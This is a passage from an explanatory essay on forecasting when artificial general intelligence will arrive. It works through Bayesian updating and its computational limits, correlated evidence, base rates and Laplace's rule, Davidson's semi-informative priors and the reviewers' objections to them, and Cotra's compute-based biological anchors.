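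The difficulty comes from the evidence. Without any, the forecaster could simulate the network by drawing a value for each variable in turn, and 10,000 runs would usually give a probability to within about one percentage point, however many variables there were. To condition on evidence, she can throw away the runs that don't match it. If the evidence had a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, she needs about ten billion runs to be left with 10,000. Twenty independent facts, each with a probability of one half, have about that chance of occurring together. Under the requirement of total evidence she should use all her evidence, but the more she uses, the slower this method becomes.

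### Networks that avoid the problem

These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, but a particular network may still be easy. One with ten yes-or-no variables has only 1,024 combinations of values, whatever its structure. For larger networks, Kwisthout collects conditions under which calculation is feasible.

| Condition | What is feasible |
|---|---|
| The variables have few values and can be handled in small overlapping groups (low "treewidth") | Exact calculation |
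| There is no evidence, and an error of a few percentage points is acceptable | Simulation |
| The evidence was not very improbable beforehand | Simulation, discarding the runs that don't match |
| No probability in the tables changes by a large factor when the parents change, and there are few pieces of evidence | Simulation that weights the runs |
| Each variable has few parents, but nothing else is limited | No method that is fast in every case |

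The fourth row comes from Dagum and Luby (1997), *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, in which they describe their method as the first that is provably fast on every network without extreme probabilities. Huggins concludes that near-certain links between variables cause the trouble, because they let a network represent a logic puzzle. A test that a system passes with probability 0.6 if AGI is near and 0.3 if it is not causes no trouble, but a company that never announces failed tests does, because the probability of an announcement after a failure is then exactly zero. Definitions have the same effect when one kind of AGI logically implies another.

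Relaxing the problem in other ways may not help. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* argues that several relaxed versions of the counting problem, which practitioners adopted to save time, are in theory no faster to solve.

A forecaster who draws her own network will probably run out of defensible probabilities before she runs out of computing power.

### What an unreachable standard is good for

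Bayes' rule can guide a forecaster who has only rough numbers. She can disagree with a colleague about whether the likelihood ratio is 1.5 or 3 and still agree that the evidence should raise her probability.

The rule also exposes mistakes that are hard to see otherwise. Take the test in the network above. With no other evidence, a pass should move the forecaster from 20% to 33%, and a failure should move her to 12.5%. She expects a pass 36% of the time, and

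0.36 × 33.3% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 20%.

The average of the two answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is, must equal her starting probability. Someone who would become more confident after a pass but no less confident after a failure is therefore making a mistake, even if we don't know the right likelihoods.

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximizing expected utility after allowing for the time and effort that thinking takes. Imagine a foundation that could spend $300,000 on a program that will save $1 million if AGI arrives by 2040 and nothing otherwise. If the foundation puts the probability of AGI by then at 20%, the expected saving is $200,000, so the program isn't worth funding. Suppose a month of research has a 1 in 4 chance of raising the estimate to 40% and a 3 in 4 chance of lowering it to about 13%. At 40%, the program would have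 an expected net benefit of $100,000, and at 13% the foundation still wouldn't fund it. The research is therefore worth a quarter of $100,000, or $25,000. If it costs more than that, the foundation should keep its rough estimate of 20%.

On this account, a quick estimate is rational if a better one would take more effort than it's worth. Estimating the value of further research also takes research, which creates a regress. In practice people cut it short with a rule of thumb, such as spending more time on a forecast when a plausible change in it would alter a large decision.

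### Probabilities for calculations nobody has done

Good's advice doesn't cover what to believe before the calculation is finished. Suppose the forecaster has written down all 800 numbers and wants to know whether they imply a probability of AGI above 30%. Her numbers already determine the answer, so an ideal Bayesian would be certain of it. She isn't, and it seems reasonable for her to be 60% confident that the answer is yes and to revise that as the computer runs.

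Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI, took up this problem in *Logical Induction* (2016). They asked how a computer program could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims that it has not yet proved or refuted. Their answer uses a market in which the program sets a daily price, between $0 and $1, for a share in each claim on a growing list. A share is worth $1 if its claim is true, and the price serves as the program's probability for that claim.

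The traders in this market are all the strategies that a computer could carry out reasonably quickly using past prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below some fixed amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can set prices that no such trader can exploit. The program simulates more and more of the traders, gives each a limited budget, and searches for prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit.

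This relaxes the betting argument for the laws of probability. That argument rules out any set of beliefs that a bettor could exploit, even if finding the right bets would take a billion years of computing. Garrabrant and colleagues call a program that meets their standard a logical inductor, and it only has to withstand bettors with realistic computing power.

If a program meets this standard, the price of each claim settles down over time, and the final prices obey the laws of probability. The program can also learn that claims following a certain pattern tend to be true, long before it can prove each one. If no fast method can distinguish the distant digits of π from random ones, the program will price "this digit is a 7" at close to 10 cents until it has had time to calculate the digit.

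None of this gives a forecaster a usable method. The guarantees apply only in the long run, with no practical limit on how long the program may keep making exploitable errors, and running it takes far too much computation for real questions. The result does show that a reasoner can be uncertain about logic and still meet a demanding standard of consistency.

### Five reports, or one report five times

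People who update on several pieces of evidence usually multiply the likelihood ratios together. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20% and reads five reports, each of which would double her odds of AGI by 2040 if she had read it alone. Multiplying takes her odds from 0.25 to 0.25 × 2⁵ = 8, a probability of 89%. If all five reports repeat a single laboratory announcement, she should double her odds only once, to 0.5, a probability of 33%.

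Bayes' rule gives the correct multiplier for the second report as

P(E₂ | H, E₁) / P(E₂ | not-H, E₁).

Once she has read the first report, the second report's ratio is how much more likely it is to appear if AGI is coming by 2040 than if it is not. If the second report is a copy of the first, its ratio is 1, because the copy was going to appear either way. Multiplying the original ratios is correct if the reports are independent of each other given H, and also given not-H. They don't have to be independent overall. Five separate tests of the same system will tend to agree because they all reflect how capable it is.

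The shortcut is popular because it saves a lot of work. Fully describing how five yes-or-no reports depend on AGI takes 62 numbers, while the shortcut takes 10. Drawn as a network, its only arrows go from H to each report, so there are no loops and the arithmetic is easy.

Even a small suspicion of copying also changes the answer a lot. Suppose a forecaster has five reports, all positive, and each had a probability of 0.6 of being positive if AGI is coming by 2040 and 0.3 if it is not. The forecaster thinks the reports are probably independent but might all come from one source.

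| Probability, beforehand, that all five share a source | Probability of AGI by 2040 afterward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 89% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 36% |
| 100% | 33% |

A 10% suspicion that the five reports share a common source lowers her probability from 89% to 50%. Their agreement is evidence of copying, because copies always agree and five independent reports would rarely all be positive. Under the assumptions in the 10% row, it raises the probability of a common source from 10% to about 70%.

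*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives an example from debates about AI. Suppose a theory of AI gave a low probability to a language model being as capable as GPT-4, or to training on human feedback successfully controlling how such a model behaves. These surprises count against the theory. Researchers also found that they could steer language models by training a small number of added parameters or by altering a model's internal activity directly. But once training on human feedback has worked, almost any theory will predict that these methods work too, so a critic who counts each new paper as more evidence against the theory is counting much the same surprise again.

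The post observes that people often remember several impressions that point the same way and forget that they all came from one source. It recommends checking whether any of the evidence behind a large combined update was surprising. If none of it was, the likelihoods are probably wrong.

The remedy is to add the common source to the network or, more simply, to group the evidence by source and count each source once. Five news stories about one announcement make one group. Five test scores for one model are harder to classify because they share the model's training data, and perhaps a leak of the test questions, but measure different skills. Experts who have read the same papers present a similar problem. Grouping too aggressively also causes errors, since a forecaster who counts five independent reports as one stays at 33% when she should be at 89%.

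### What does "approximately Bayesian" mean?

Many psychologists describe perception and reasoning as Bayesian calculation. When critics point out that the calculations are intractable, a common answer is that the mind approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argue in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation alone doesn't solve the problem.

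Their example is finding the most probable explanation, meaning the combination of true and false hypotheses that is most probable given the evidence. This is NP-hard, and so is finding a combination that is almost as probable, or one whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, whatever the threshold. They accept that approximate methods often run quickly and give good answers. They think this is because the methods work on a limited range of problems, so a person who claims to approximate Bayes should say what makes her problems easy.

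Another defense, from Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, is that people might behave as if they had done the Bayesian calculation without actually doing it, just as birds fly without knowing any aerodynamics. *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and colleagues, 2014) rejects this defense on the grounds that an intractable problem is hard for every procedure, conscious or not. If people use rules of thumb instead, their answers will differ from the Bayesian ones in infinitely many cases, and the Bayesian model no longer describes what they do.

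Those arguments are about how people think, so someone who treats Bayes' rule as a standard can accept all of them. Nobody can calculate perfect play in chess, but some moves are better than others, and players improve by trying to find them. But chess players with bad rules of thumb lose games, which gives them feedback. A forecaster of AGI gets almost no such feedback, and she can't check her estimate against the exact answer because nobody can calculate it.

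So it isn't clear what a forecaster means when she calls her method approximately Bayesian. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes?*, considers three ways to understand the claim that the mind approximates one calculation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each. The forecaster might mean that her number is close to the exact one, which she can't check. Or she might mean that her method would reach the exact number with unlimited time, but she would still know little about how close it gets in an afternoon. She could at least try the method on small networks that a computer can solve exactly. If it fails to account for shared sources or the starting probability there, she has no reason to trust it on a larger problem.

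### When every model is wrong

An exact calculation would still depend on the network being right. Gelman and Yao, statisticians who use Bayesian methods themselves, stress in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics* (2020) that Bayesian reasoning is consistent only within an assumed model.

Gelman and Yao give an example in which a standard model leads to bad bets. An experiment estimates an effect at one standard error above zero, which most researchers would regard as noise. With a flat prior, which treats every possible effect size as equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the effect is positive is 84%, equivalent to offering odds of about 5 to 1. They remark that Bayesians who regularly made such bets would have lost all their money years ago. They consider it more reasonable to use a prior centered on zero that expects effects of about one standard error, which gives 76%. A forecaster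 who tries to be neutral by treating all rates of AI progress as equally plausible could become overconfident in the same way.

Averaging over several models doesn't solve the problem if all of them are wrong. Suppose a forecaster has two models of AI progress, and each year's data are 1.5 times as probable under the first as under the second. If she starts with equal confidence in both, after ten years the odds are 58 to 1 in favor of the first, and she is 98% confident in it. She reaches this confidence even if both models are wrong, because the calculation assumes that one of them is true. Gelman and Yao prefer methods that combine models according to how well they predict, without assuming that any of them is correct.

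They also think that no list of models can be complete. Scientists use a model until it fails, then build a better one and use that until it fails too. Each failure reveals something the existing models left out, so a researcher can't have put the next model on her list in advance. Conditionalisation doesn't cover inventing a new model in response to surprising data.

A Bayesian can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but nobody knows how likely the evidence would be under an unknown hypothesis. Suppose a forecaster reserves 10% for it and divides the rest as before, with 18% for AGI by 2040 and 72% against. She then sees evidence that has a probability of 0.6 under the first of these two hypotheses and 0.3 under the second. Her updated probability of AGI by 2040 could be anywhere from 25% to 49%, depending on how well the unknown hypothesis predicts the evidence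 and whether it implies AGI by then.

Gelman and Yao suggest keeping Bayesian methods and treating a strange result as a sign that the model omits something the modeler believes. If a forecaster's network gives a 95% chance of AGI within two years and she would refuse to bet at anything like those odds, she should look for the belief behind her refusal and add it to the network. This is sensible advice, but it means that she uses her judgement to correct the calculation as well as the other way round.

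### Should anyone try to imitate the ideal?

Ngo objects to using an ideal Bayesian as a model for human thinking or for AI, though not to Bayesian statistics. His first example is Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block that answers every question by looking it up in a gigantic table. A machine with a table of the best responses to every situation would behave perfectly, but we couldn't learn much about thinking by studying it. Ngo argues that an ideal Bayesian is similar because, to allow for every hypothesis, it would have to simulate every possible universe, which isn't how people reason.

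He then imagines someone who takes the advice to be "more Bayesian" literally. She shouldn't copy an ideal Bayesian in every respect, because she has limits that the ideal lacks. She should still learn from things she observed years ago, although an ideal Bayesian would already have absorbed that evidence. She shouldn't spend time on the possibility that a demon is deceiving her, even though the ideal considers every hypothesis. And she should keep testing her ideas by making predictions in advance, which gains the ideal nothing but protects her from convincing herself afterward that she had expected the result all along.

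Ngo agrees that people should think in degrees of belief, start from base rates and update often. He thinks each habit should be justified separately, because appealing to an ideal adds only an illusion of objectivity. A reader of his post replies that a good engine designer knows the theory of a perfectly efficient engine, even though nobody improves a car by writing equations on its engine. The reply is fair if the theory helps forecasters find mistakes, as it does with double counting, but it doesn't show that each step toward the ideal is an improvement.

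The philosopher Julia Staffel addresses that problem most fully in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), where she argues that people who can't satisfy the laws of probability exactly can still benefit from coming closer to them. Suppose someone is 60% confident that AGI will arrive by 2040 and 60% confident that it won't. They would pay $1.20 for a pair of bets, one on each outcome, that is certain to return $1. If they lower both figures to 55%, their certain loss falls from 20 cents to 10, and their Brier score improves from 0.52 to 0.505 either way. At 50% each, the loss disappears and the score is 0.50.

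She could also become consistent by moving to 90% and 10%, but if AGI then failed to arrive by 2040, her score would be 1.62, far worse than before. Staffel's defense therefore covers only some ways of approaching the ideal. It also concerns only consistency, and a forecaster can be perfectly consistent while misjudging what her evidence supports.

The five copied reports show that moving closer to the ideal in one respect can make a forecast less accurate. A forecaster who reads one report and ignores the rest breaks the requirement to use all her evidence, but she gets the correct answer of 33%. If she reads all five and multiplies the ratios, she uses more of her evidence but gets 89%. Unless she can tell which reports share a source, she may do better with fewer of them.

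## Second view: start from base rates and a few facts

A forecaster can also start with a few facts that are easy to establish, such as how long people have worked on a problem without solving it, and deliberately set aside the rest of her evidence. She puts those facts into a formula that anyone can check, and only then considers what else she knows.

### The outside view

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed the idea with Amos Tversky, calls this the outside view. Someone taking the outside view predicts how a project will go by looking at how often similar projects succeeded or how long they took. Those projects are the reference class, and the result is the base rate. Someone taking the inside view relies instead on the project's own plan and details.

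Kahneman's best-known example is his own mistake. He and some colleagues in Israel were writing a school textbook on decision-making, and everyone in the group expected to finish in about two years. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar groups had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he wrote down his own estimate. They finished the book eight years later.

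People who can list a project's steps still can't predict the illnesses and quarrels that will delay it. A base rate allows for such delays because other projects had them too. For a Bayesian, the base rate is a prior, and the details of the project are evidence that should move it only as far as the likelihoods justify.

AGI has no past cases to count. The economist Robin Hanson has compared its arrival to the beginnings of farming and industry, each of which sped up economic growth. But two cases give only a very rough base rate. A forecaster can at least count the years in which researchers tried to build AGI and failed.

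### Laplace's rule of succession

Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen on every day so far. His method works equally well for a run of failures. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and treat every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible beforehand. If we knew p, the chance of n failures in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all the values of p gives

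P(n failures) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1).

In the same way, the chance of n + 1 failures is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next year fails too:

P(next year fails | n failures) = (n + 1)/(n + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives the same answer as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real observations, then taking the frequency of successes.

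Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies the rule to AGI. He wrote the report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. By AGI he means computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He dates the field to the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, so by the end of 2020 it had failed for 64 years. The chance of 16 more failures is

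65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, 

with each numerator cancelling the denominator before it, which leaves 65/81, or 80%. Laplace's rule therefore gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2036.

The rule's early predictions are too high. It gives the first year of research a 50% chance of producing AGI, and the first ten years a 91% chance. Nobody who knew how ambitious research projects usually go would have given odds that high in 1956. The early predictions also depend on an arbitrary choice of units. If each month counts as a trial instead of each year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

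Davidson warns against assuming that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, a popular shortcut that comes from the same rule. For example, a new building that has stood for a month will probably stand much longer than another month, because most buildings do.

### Four inputs instead of none

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster set four inputs. He calls the result a semi-informative prior because the forecaster chooses these inputs using common sense and reference classes.

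The *first-trial probability* is the chance that the first trial succeeds. Laplace's rule fixes it at 1/2, and Davidson writes it as 1/X.

The number of *virtual successes*, v, controls how fast the forecaster loses hope. After n failures, her probability that the next trial succeeds is

1/(X + n/v).

Suppose she starts with a 1/100 chance of success per year and then sees 50 years of failure. Her estimate falls only to 1/105 if she uses 10 virtual successes, to 1/150 if she uses 1, and to 1/600 if she uses 0.1. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 far too large, since 50 failures are no great surprise to someone who expected a 1% chance each year. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

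The *start date* determines which failures she includes. The *definition of a trial* determines whether she counts years, research effort or computing power.

With one virtual success, the yearly chances of failure cancel as they did for Laplace, and the chance of no success in m more trials after n failures is

(X + n − 1)/(X + n + m − 1).

Setting X = 2 gives Laplace's 65/81. With X = 300, the chance of failure is 363/379, so AGI has about a 4% chance of arriving by 2036.

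| First-trial probability | AGI within 100 years of 1956 | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 3% | 0.5% |

The other inputs matter much less when each trial is one year. At a first-trial probability of 1/300, halving the virtual successes lowers the answer from 4.2% to 3.6%, and starting the count in 2000 raises it to 4.8%. The count could also start in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Counting every year since then as a full trial would lower the answer to 0.2%, but technology changed slowly for most of that period. When Davidson weights each year by technological progress, the years before 1956 amount to about 139 trials, and the answer is 3.1%.

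### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Davidson uses four reference classes to choose the input that matters most.

| Reference class | First-trial probability it suggests | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3000; about 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one | Most |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
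| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

For the class he trusts most, he lists eleven past achievements, which took a median of 75 years. He uses the technologies under development in 2020 as a check, because a method that predicted a revolution from every ambitious field would predict far too many. The figure for conjectures comes from AI Impacts, which found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year of research.

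Davidson settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess, and calls all the arguments for these numbers fairly weak. The conjectures have the best data, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI. The list of achievements is more relevant, but successful fields are easier to remember than failed ones. He tries to correct for this in his cautious estimate.

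### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting years treats 1960 and 2019 alike, although many more people worked on AI in 2019. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done. He uses percentages because he is unsure how much work AGI will take, even to within a factor of ten.

To set the first-trial probability, he assumes that a field growing at a typical rate should get the same forecast as before. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by about 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014. He estimates from the number of published papers that AI research grows by about 11% a year, which gives roughly two and a half times as many trials each year as 4.3% growth would. The 64 years of failure then count as about 159, and the next 16 years as about 40. With X = 300, the formula gives 8%, twice the earlier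 answer.

Faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as the number of future chances. If the field has grown at a constant rate since 1956, no growth rate can raise the probability above 20% in this version of the model.

Davidson's third definition of a trial is a 1% increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop an AI system. To choose a first-trial probability for it, he draws partly on rough estimates of the computation involved in human learning and in evolution. His results for AGI by 2036 are:

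| Definition of a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from about 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The computing figures rely on forecasts made in 2020 or 2021. Davidson assumed that by 2036 the most expensive training run would cost $100 million in his cautious case and $100 billion in his aggressive case. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending passed the cautious figure thirteen years early.

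This doesn't automatically raise the forecast. On Davidson's figures, computing power for the largest system had increased tenfold nearly 18 times between 1956 and 2020. Take an illustrative rule that gave AGI an even chance of arriving within the first 18 tenfold increases. After n increases without AGI, its chance of arriving within the next m is

m/(18 + n + m).

A forecaster in 2020 who expects four more increases by 2036 gets a 4/40, or 10%, probability of AGI by then. Suppose three of them happen by 2025 without producing AGI. If she still expects only four in total, one is left and her probability falls to 2.5%. If she now expects four more after 2025, it is 9.3%. Rapid growth raises her forecast only if she expects enough further growth.

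The model does not include what the additional computing power achieved. In the model, a system that can write working software and one that can barely complete a sentence are both failures, because neither is AGI.

### Weighing competing rules

Davidson gives each rule an initial weight, then updates the weights by how well each rule predicted that there would be no AGI by 2020. This is ordinary conditionalisation, with the rules as hypotheses. For example, a forecaster might start with equal confidence in three first-trial probabilities and treat each calendar year as a trial.

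| First-trial probability | Initial weight | Chance it gave to no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

The simple average of the last column is 9.5%. It falls to 5.4% when the average uses the updated weights, because the most optimistic rule has lost most of its weight.

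He also gives some weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. If the probability of this is 20% in 1956, and the first-trial probability is 1/300 if AGI can be built, the 20% rises to 23% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it rises to 67%, and the forecast for 2036 is only 5.9%. So beyond a certain point, a higher first-trial probability leads to a lower forecast today.

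| | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, for a calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Initial weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Initial weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on computing power | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Initial weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
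| AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The low and high estimates also use different start dates and growth forecasts. Davidson considers both estimates fairly extreme because each combines several assumptions that push it in the same direction. He set the weights by intuition, so the range from 1% to 18% reflects how much the answer varies across inputs he finds plausible, rather than a statistical margin of error.

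### How much work do the 64 years do?

Past failures lower the forecast less than one might expect. Someone who starts at 1/300 is at 1/364 after 64 failures, so her forecast still depends mostly on her starting estimate. Davidson concludes that a skeptic who gives AGI by 2036 a probability of about 1% can't justify it by pointing to decades of failure. She has to believe that AGI always looked likely to take many hundreds of years, or else rely on evidence that the model leaves out.

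The same arithmetic poses a difficulty for Davidson, because nobody recorded a first-trial probability in 1956, and anyone who chooses one now knows how the following decades went. He says he sometimes adjusted the inputs according to whether the resulting forecast seemed reasonable. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it means the forecast depends partly on the intuitions it was supposed to constrain.

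The choice of reference class has a similar effect. Reviewers suggested other classes to Davidson, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold. An insurer who knows two facts about Jones's age can look up people who fit both, but AGI is the only project that is ambitious, well funded, feasible in principle and aimed at automating thought. A forecaster therefore has to decide which resemblances to past projects matter, and that takes some of the detailed knowledge of AI that the outside view was meant to make unnecessary.

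Davidson responds to the worry that his method would make any wild event look likely. He argues that a forecaster who applied it to the philosopher's stone would start counting trials centuries earlier, choose a much lower first-trial probability and put more weight on the stone being impossible.

### What the reviewers objected to

Davidson published academic reviews of his report along with his replies. Hanson's *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens with a complaint about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions, so that readers have to search for them.

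A more basic objection is that research isn't a series of identical trials. AGI probably requires many advances that build on one another, so it had almost no chance of arriving in 1957. Davidson discusses this at length in his reply to the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide from the research group Epoch AI, doubted that a "first trial" can be clearly defined or given a sensible probability.

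Davidson agrees that the assumption is unrealistic but thinks it makes little difference. He tried a model in which AGI requires several independent achievements, and kept the chance of AGI within the first hundred years at 25%. The forecast for 2036 rose from 4.2% with one achievement to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with a hundred, because success in the early years becomes less likely and more of the 25% falls later. He expects other reasonable models with similar inputs to change the answer by less than a factor of two, though he calls his argument for this inconclusive.

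This reassurance holds only for someone who doesn't know how many achievements remain. Davidson's appendix considers the case where the number is known. Suppose each missing achievement has been out of reach since 1956, and Laplace's rule gives it a 20% chance by 2036. AGI then has a 20% chance by 2036 if one achievement is missing, 4% if two independent ones are, and 0.8% if three are. A fact about the state of AI research can therefore matter far more than the shape of the prior.

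Joseph Halpern, who analyzed the Monty Hall puzzle with Grünwald, also reviewed the report. He considered it the most serious attempt at the question he had seen but wouldn't have bet on its conclusions. He pointed out that each breakthrough would require new inputs, and that a hostile government or a war could change the chances midway. He suspected that ten clever people would think of more factors the report omits. Davidson accepted this and replied that readers should treat the results as one perspective.

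Halpern's main concern was the use of a single probability. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get 50%, although we know much more about the fair one. He preferred to keep a set of weighted probability distributions and choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, taking the weights into account. Davidson worked through an example in his reply:

| | Value of investing in safety research | Value of not investing |
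|---|---|---|
| AGI comes soon | 3 | 1 |
| AGI comes much later | 0 | 1 |

Of five equally weighted distributions, one has AGI coming soon and the other four have it coming much later. Averaging them gives an expected value of 3/5 for investing and 1 for not investing, which favors not investing. But someone who invests will regret it by at most 1, while someone who doesn't could regret it by 2, so Halpern's rule favors investing. Davidson replied that he had wanted to begin with the simplest analysis, and that comparing decision rules would require a model of the available actions and their value.

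### When to ignore evidence, and how to add it back

Davidson asks what someone should believe if she had gone into isolation in 1956 and since heard only about the field's growth and the absence of AGI. A forecaster who stopped at his 8% would break the requirement to use all her evidence, and Davidson doesn't recommend stopping there. Conditionalisation gives the same final answer whatever order the evidence comes in, so the forecaster can begin with these facts and take account of the rest later.

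These facts are a good starting point because they are hard to filter. A company can hide its failed tests, but people would probably notice if someone had built AGI and put it to use. Starting with them also gives her a number she can't adjust to suit the latest news.

The method is a waste of effort when the evidence it excludes is decisive. Davidson's example is predicting the release date of an iPhone that Apple has already announced. He also thinks the method is less useful when people can measure a project's progress and speed, as they can with the number of transistors on a chip. People disagree about whether they can measure progress toward AGI this way, and those who think they can will give his prior less weight.

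The easiest evidence to add is that AGI didn't arrive in the years after the report. When Davidson assumes no AGI by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8.0% to 4.6%. He suggested this adjustment for readers in 2021 who were already sure AGI was at least five years away, but a reader in 2026 can make it because those years have passed.

The forecaster needs likelihood ratios for the rest of her evidence. With calendar years, X = 300 and no AGI by the end of 2025, the formula gives AGI by 2040 a probability of about 4%. To raise that to 20%, she must think that everything else she knows is about six times as probable if AGI is coming by 2040 as if it isn't. A forecast of 50% commits her to a ratio of about 25. The calculation doesn't show whether today's systems are evidence of that strength.

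She also has to avoid counting anything twice. If she used the computing-power rule, her prior already includes growth in computing power, so news of a larger data center is fresh evidence only if it changes how much growth she expects. Davidson suggests people who trust expert surveys should move toward the experts' higher probabilities. But the experts also know how long the field has been trying and how fast it has grown, so their forecasts are partly based on the same facts as her prior.

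## Third view: model how the technology would arrive

Davidson's model leaves out what AI systems can already do, which forecasters who take a third view consider the best evidence. They ask what has to happen before AGI can exist, such as companies building enough chips or AI systems learning to complete long projects, and estimate when each will happen. If a war closed the factories that make most AI chips, a forecast that depends on chip production would change at once, unlike one based on a count of past failures.

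A causal model can also supply the likelihoods for Bayes' rule. Suppose a forecaster simulates the future 1,000 times, with different values for the uncertain inputs each time, and AGI arrives by 2040 in 600 of the runs. In 300 of those 600, AI systems are completing month-long software projects in 2027, compared with 40 of the other 400. Seeing such projects in 2027 would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.1, or 5, in favor of AGI by 2040. If the simulation's equations are wrong, this ratio is unreliable too.

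The AI Futures Project, a research group led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, builds models of this kind. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that a model lets readers see its assumptions and replace the ones they reject. It adds that only some of the group's inputs come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### Computing power and the brain

The oldest causal models compare computers with brains. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, based on an estimate of how many operations the brain performs per second. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040.

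Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy instead estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with effects at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. The calculation has four steps.

1. Estimate the computation needed with the methods of 2020. Cotra used several biological comparisons, or anchors. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ in total, which is the lowest anchor. The highest, about 10⁴¹, is an estimate of all the computation that animal brains performed over the course of evolution. She put most of her weight on figures in between, which come from the cost of training a neural network of roughly the brain's size.
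2. Estimate how fast better algorithms will reduce the requirement. Forecasters often express this as growth in "effective compute", which counts an algorithm that halves the work as equivalent to twice as many chips.
3. Estimate how much computation someone will be able to buy each year, given the price of chips and the largest sum anyone will spend.
4. For each year, add up the weights on all the requirements that the available computation would meet.

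If w_i is the weight on anchor i, the last step is

P(transformative AI by year t) = Σ_i w_i × P(requirement i ≤ effective compute in year t).

Cotra's median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI that could automate AI research would be enough.

A simplified version shows what drives the date. Suppose the largest training run in 2020 used 10²⁴ operations (the other figures are also illustrative).

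| Effective compute grows tenfold every | Requirement 10³⁰ | Requirement 10³⁴ | Requirement 10³⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2038 | 2050 | 2062 |
| 2 years | 2032 | 2040 | 2048 |
| 1 year | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 |

Uncertainty about the requirement matters less when growth is fast. Raising the requirement from 10³⁰ to 10³⁸ delays AGI by 24 years in the top row but only 8 years in the bottom row. Davidson later used the same principle in a more detailed model that also allowed for AI speeding up AI research. With his original settings, it predicted AGI in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and according to the AI Futures Project, correcting for this brings the median forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

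The first step remains the weakest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times the figure in Cotra's lowest anchor. A 100,000-fold difference corresponds to 15 years in the top row of the table and five years in the bottom row. A large enough computer might also fail to produce AGI because nobody knows how to train it. Sarma and colleagues report that influential forecasting models lack independent validation, and want outsiders to test models based on computing power as rigorously as climate models are tested.

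### Extrapolating the time horizon

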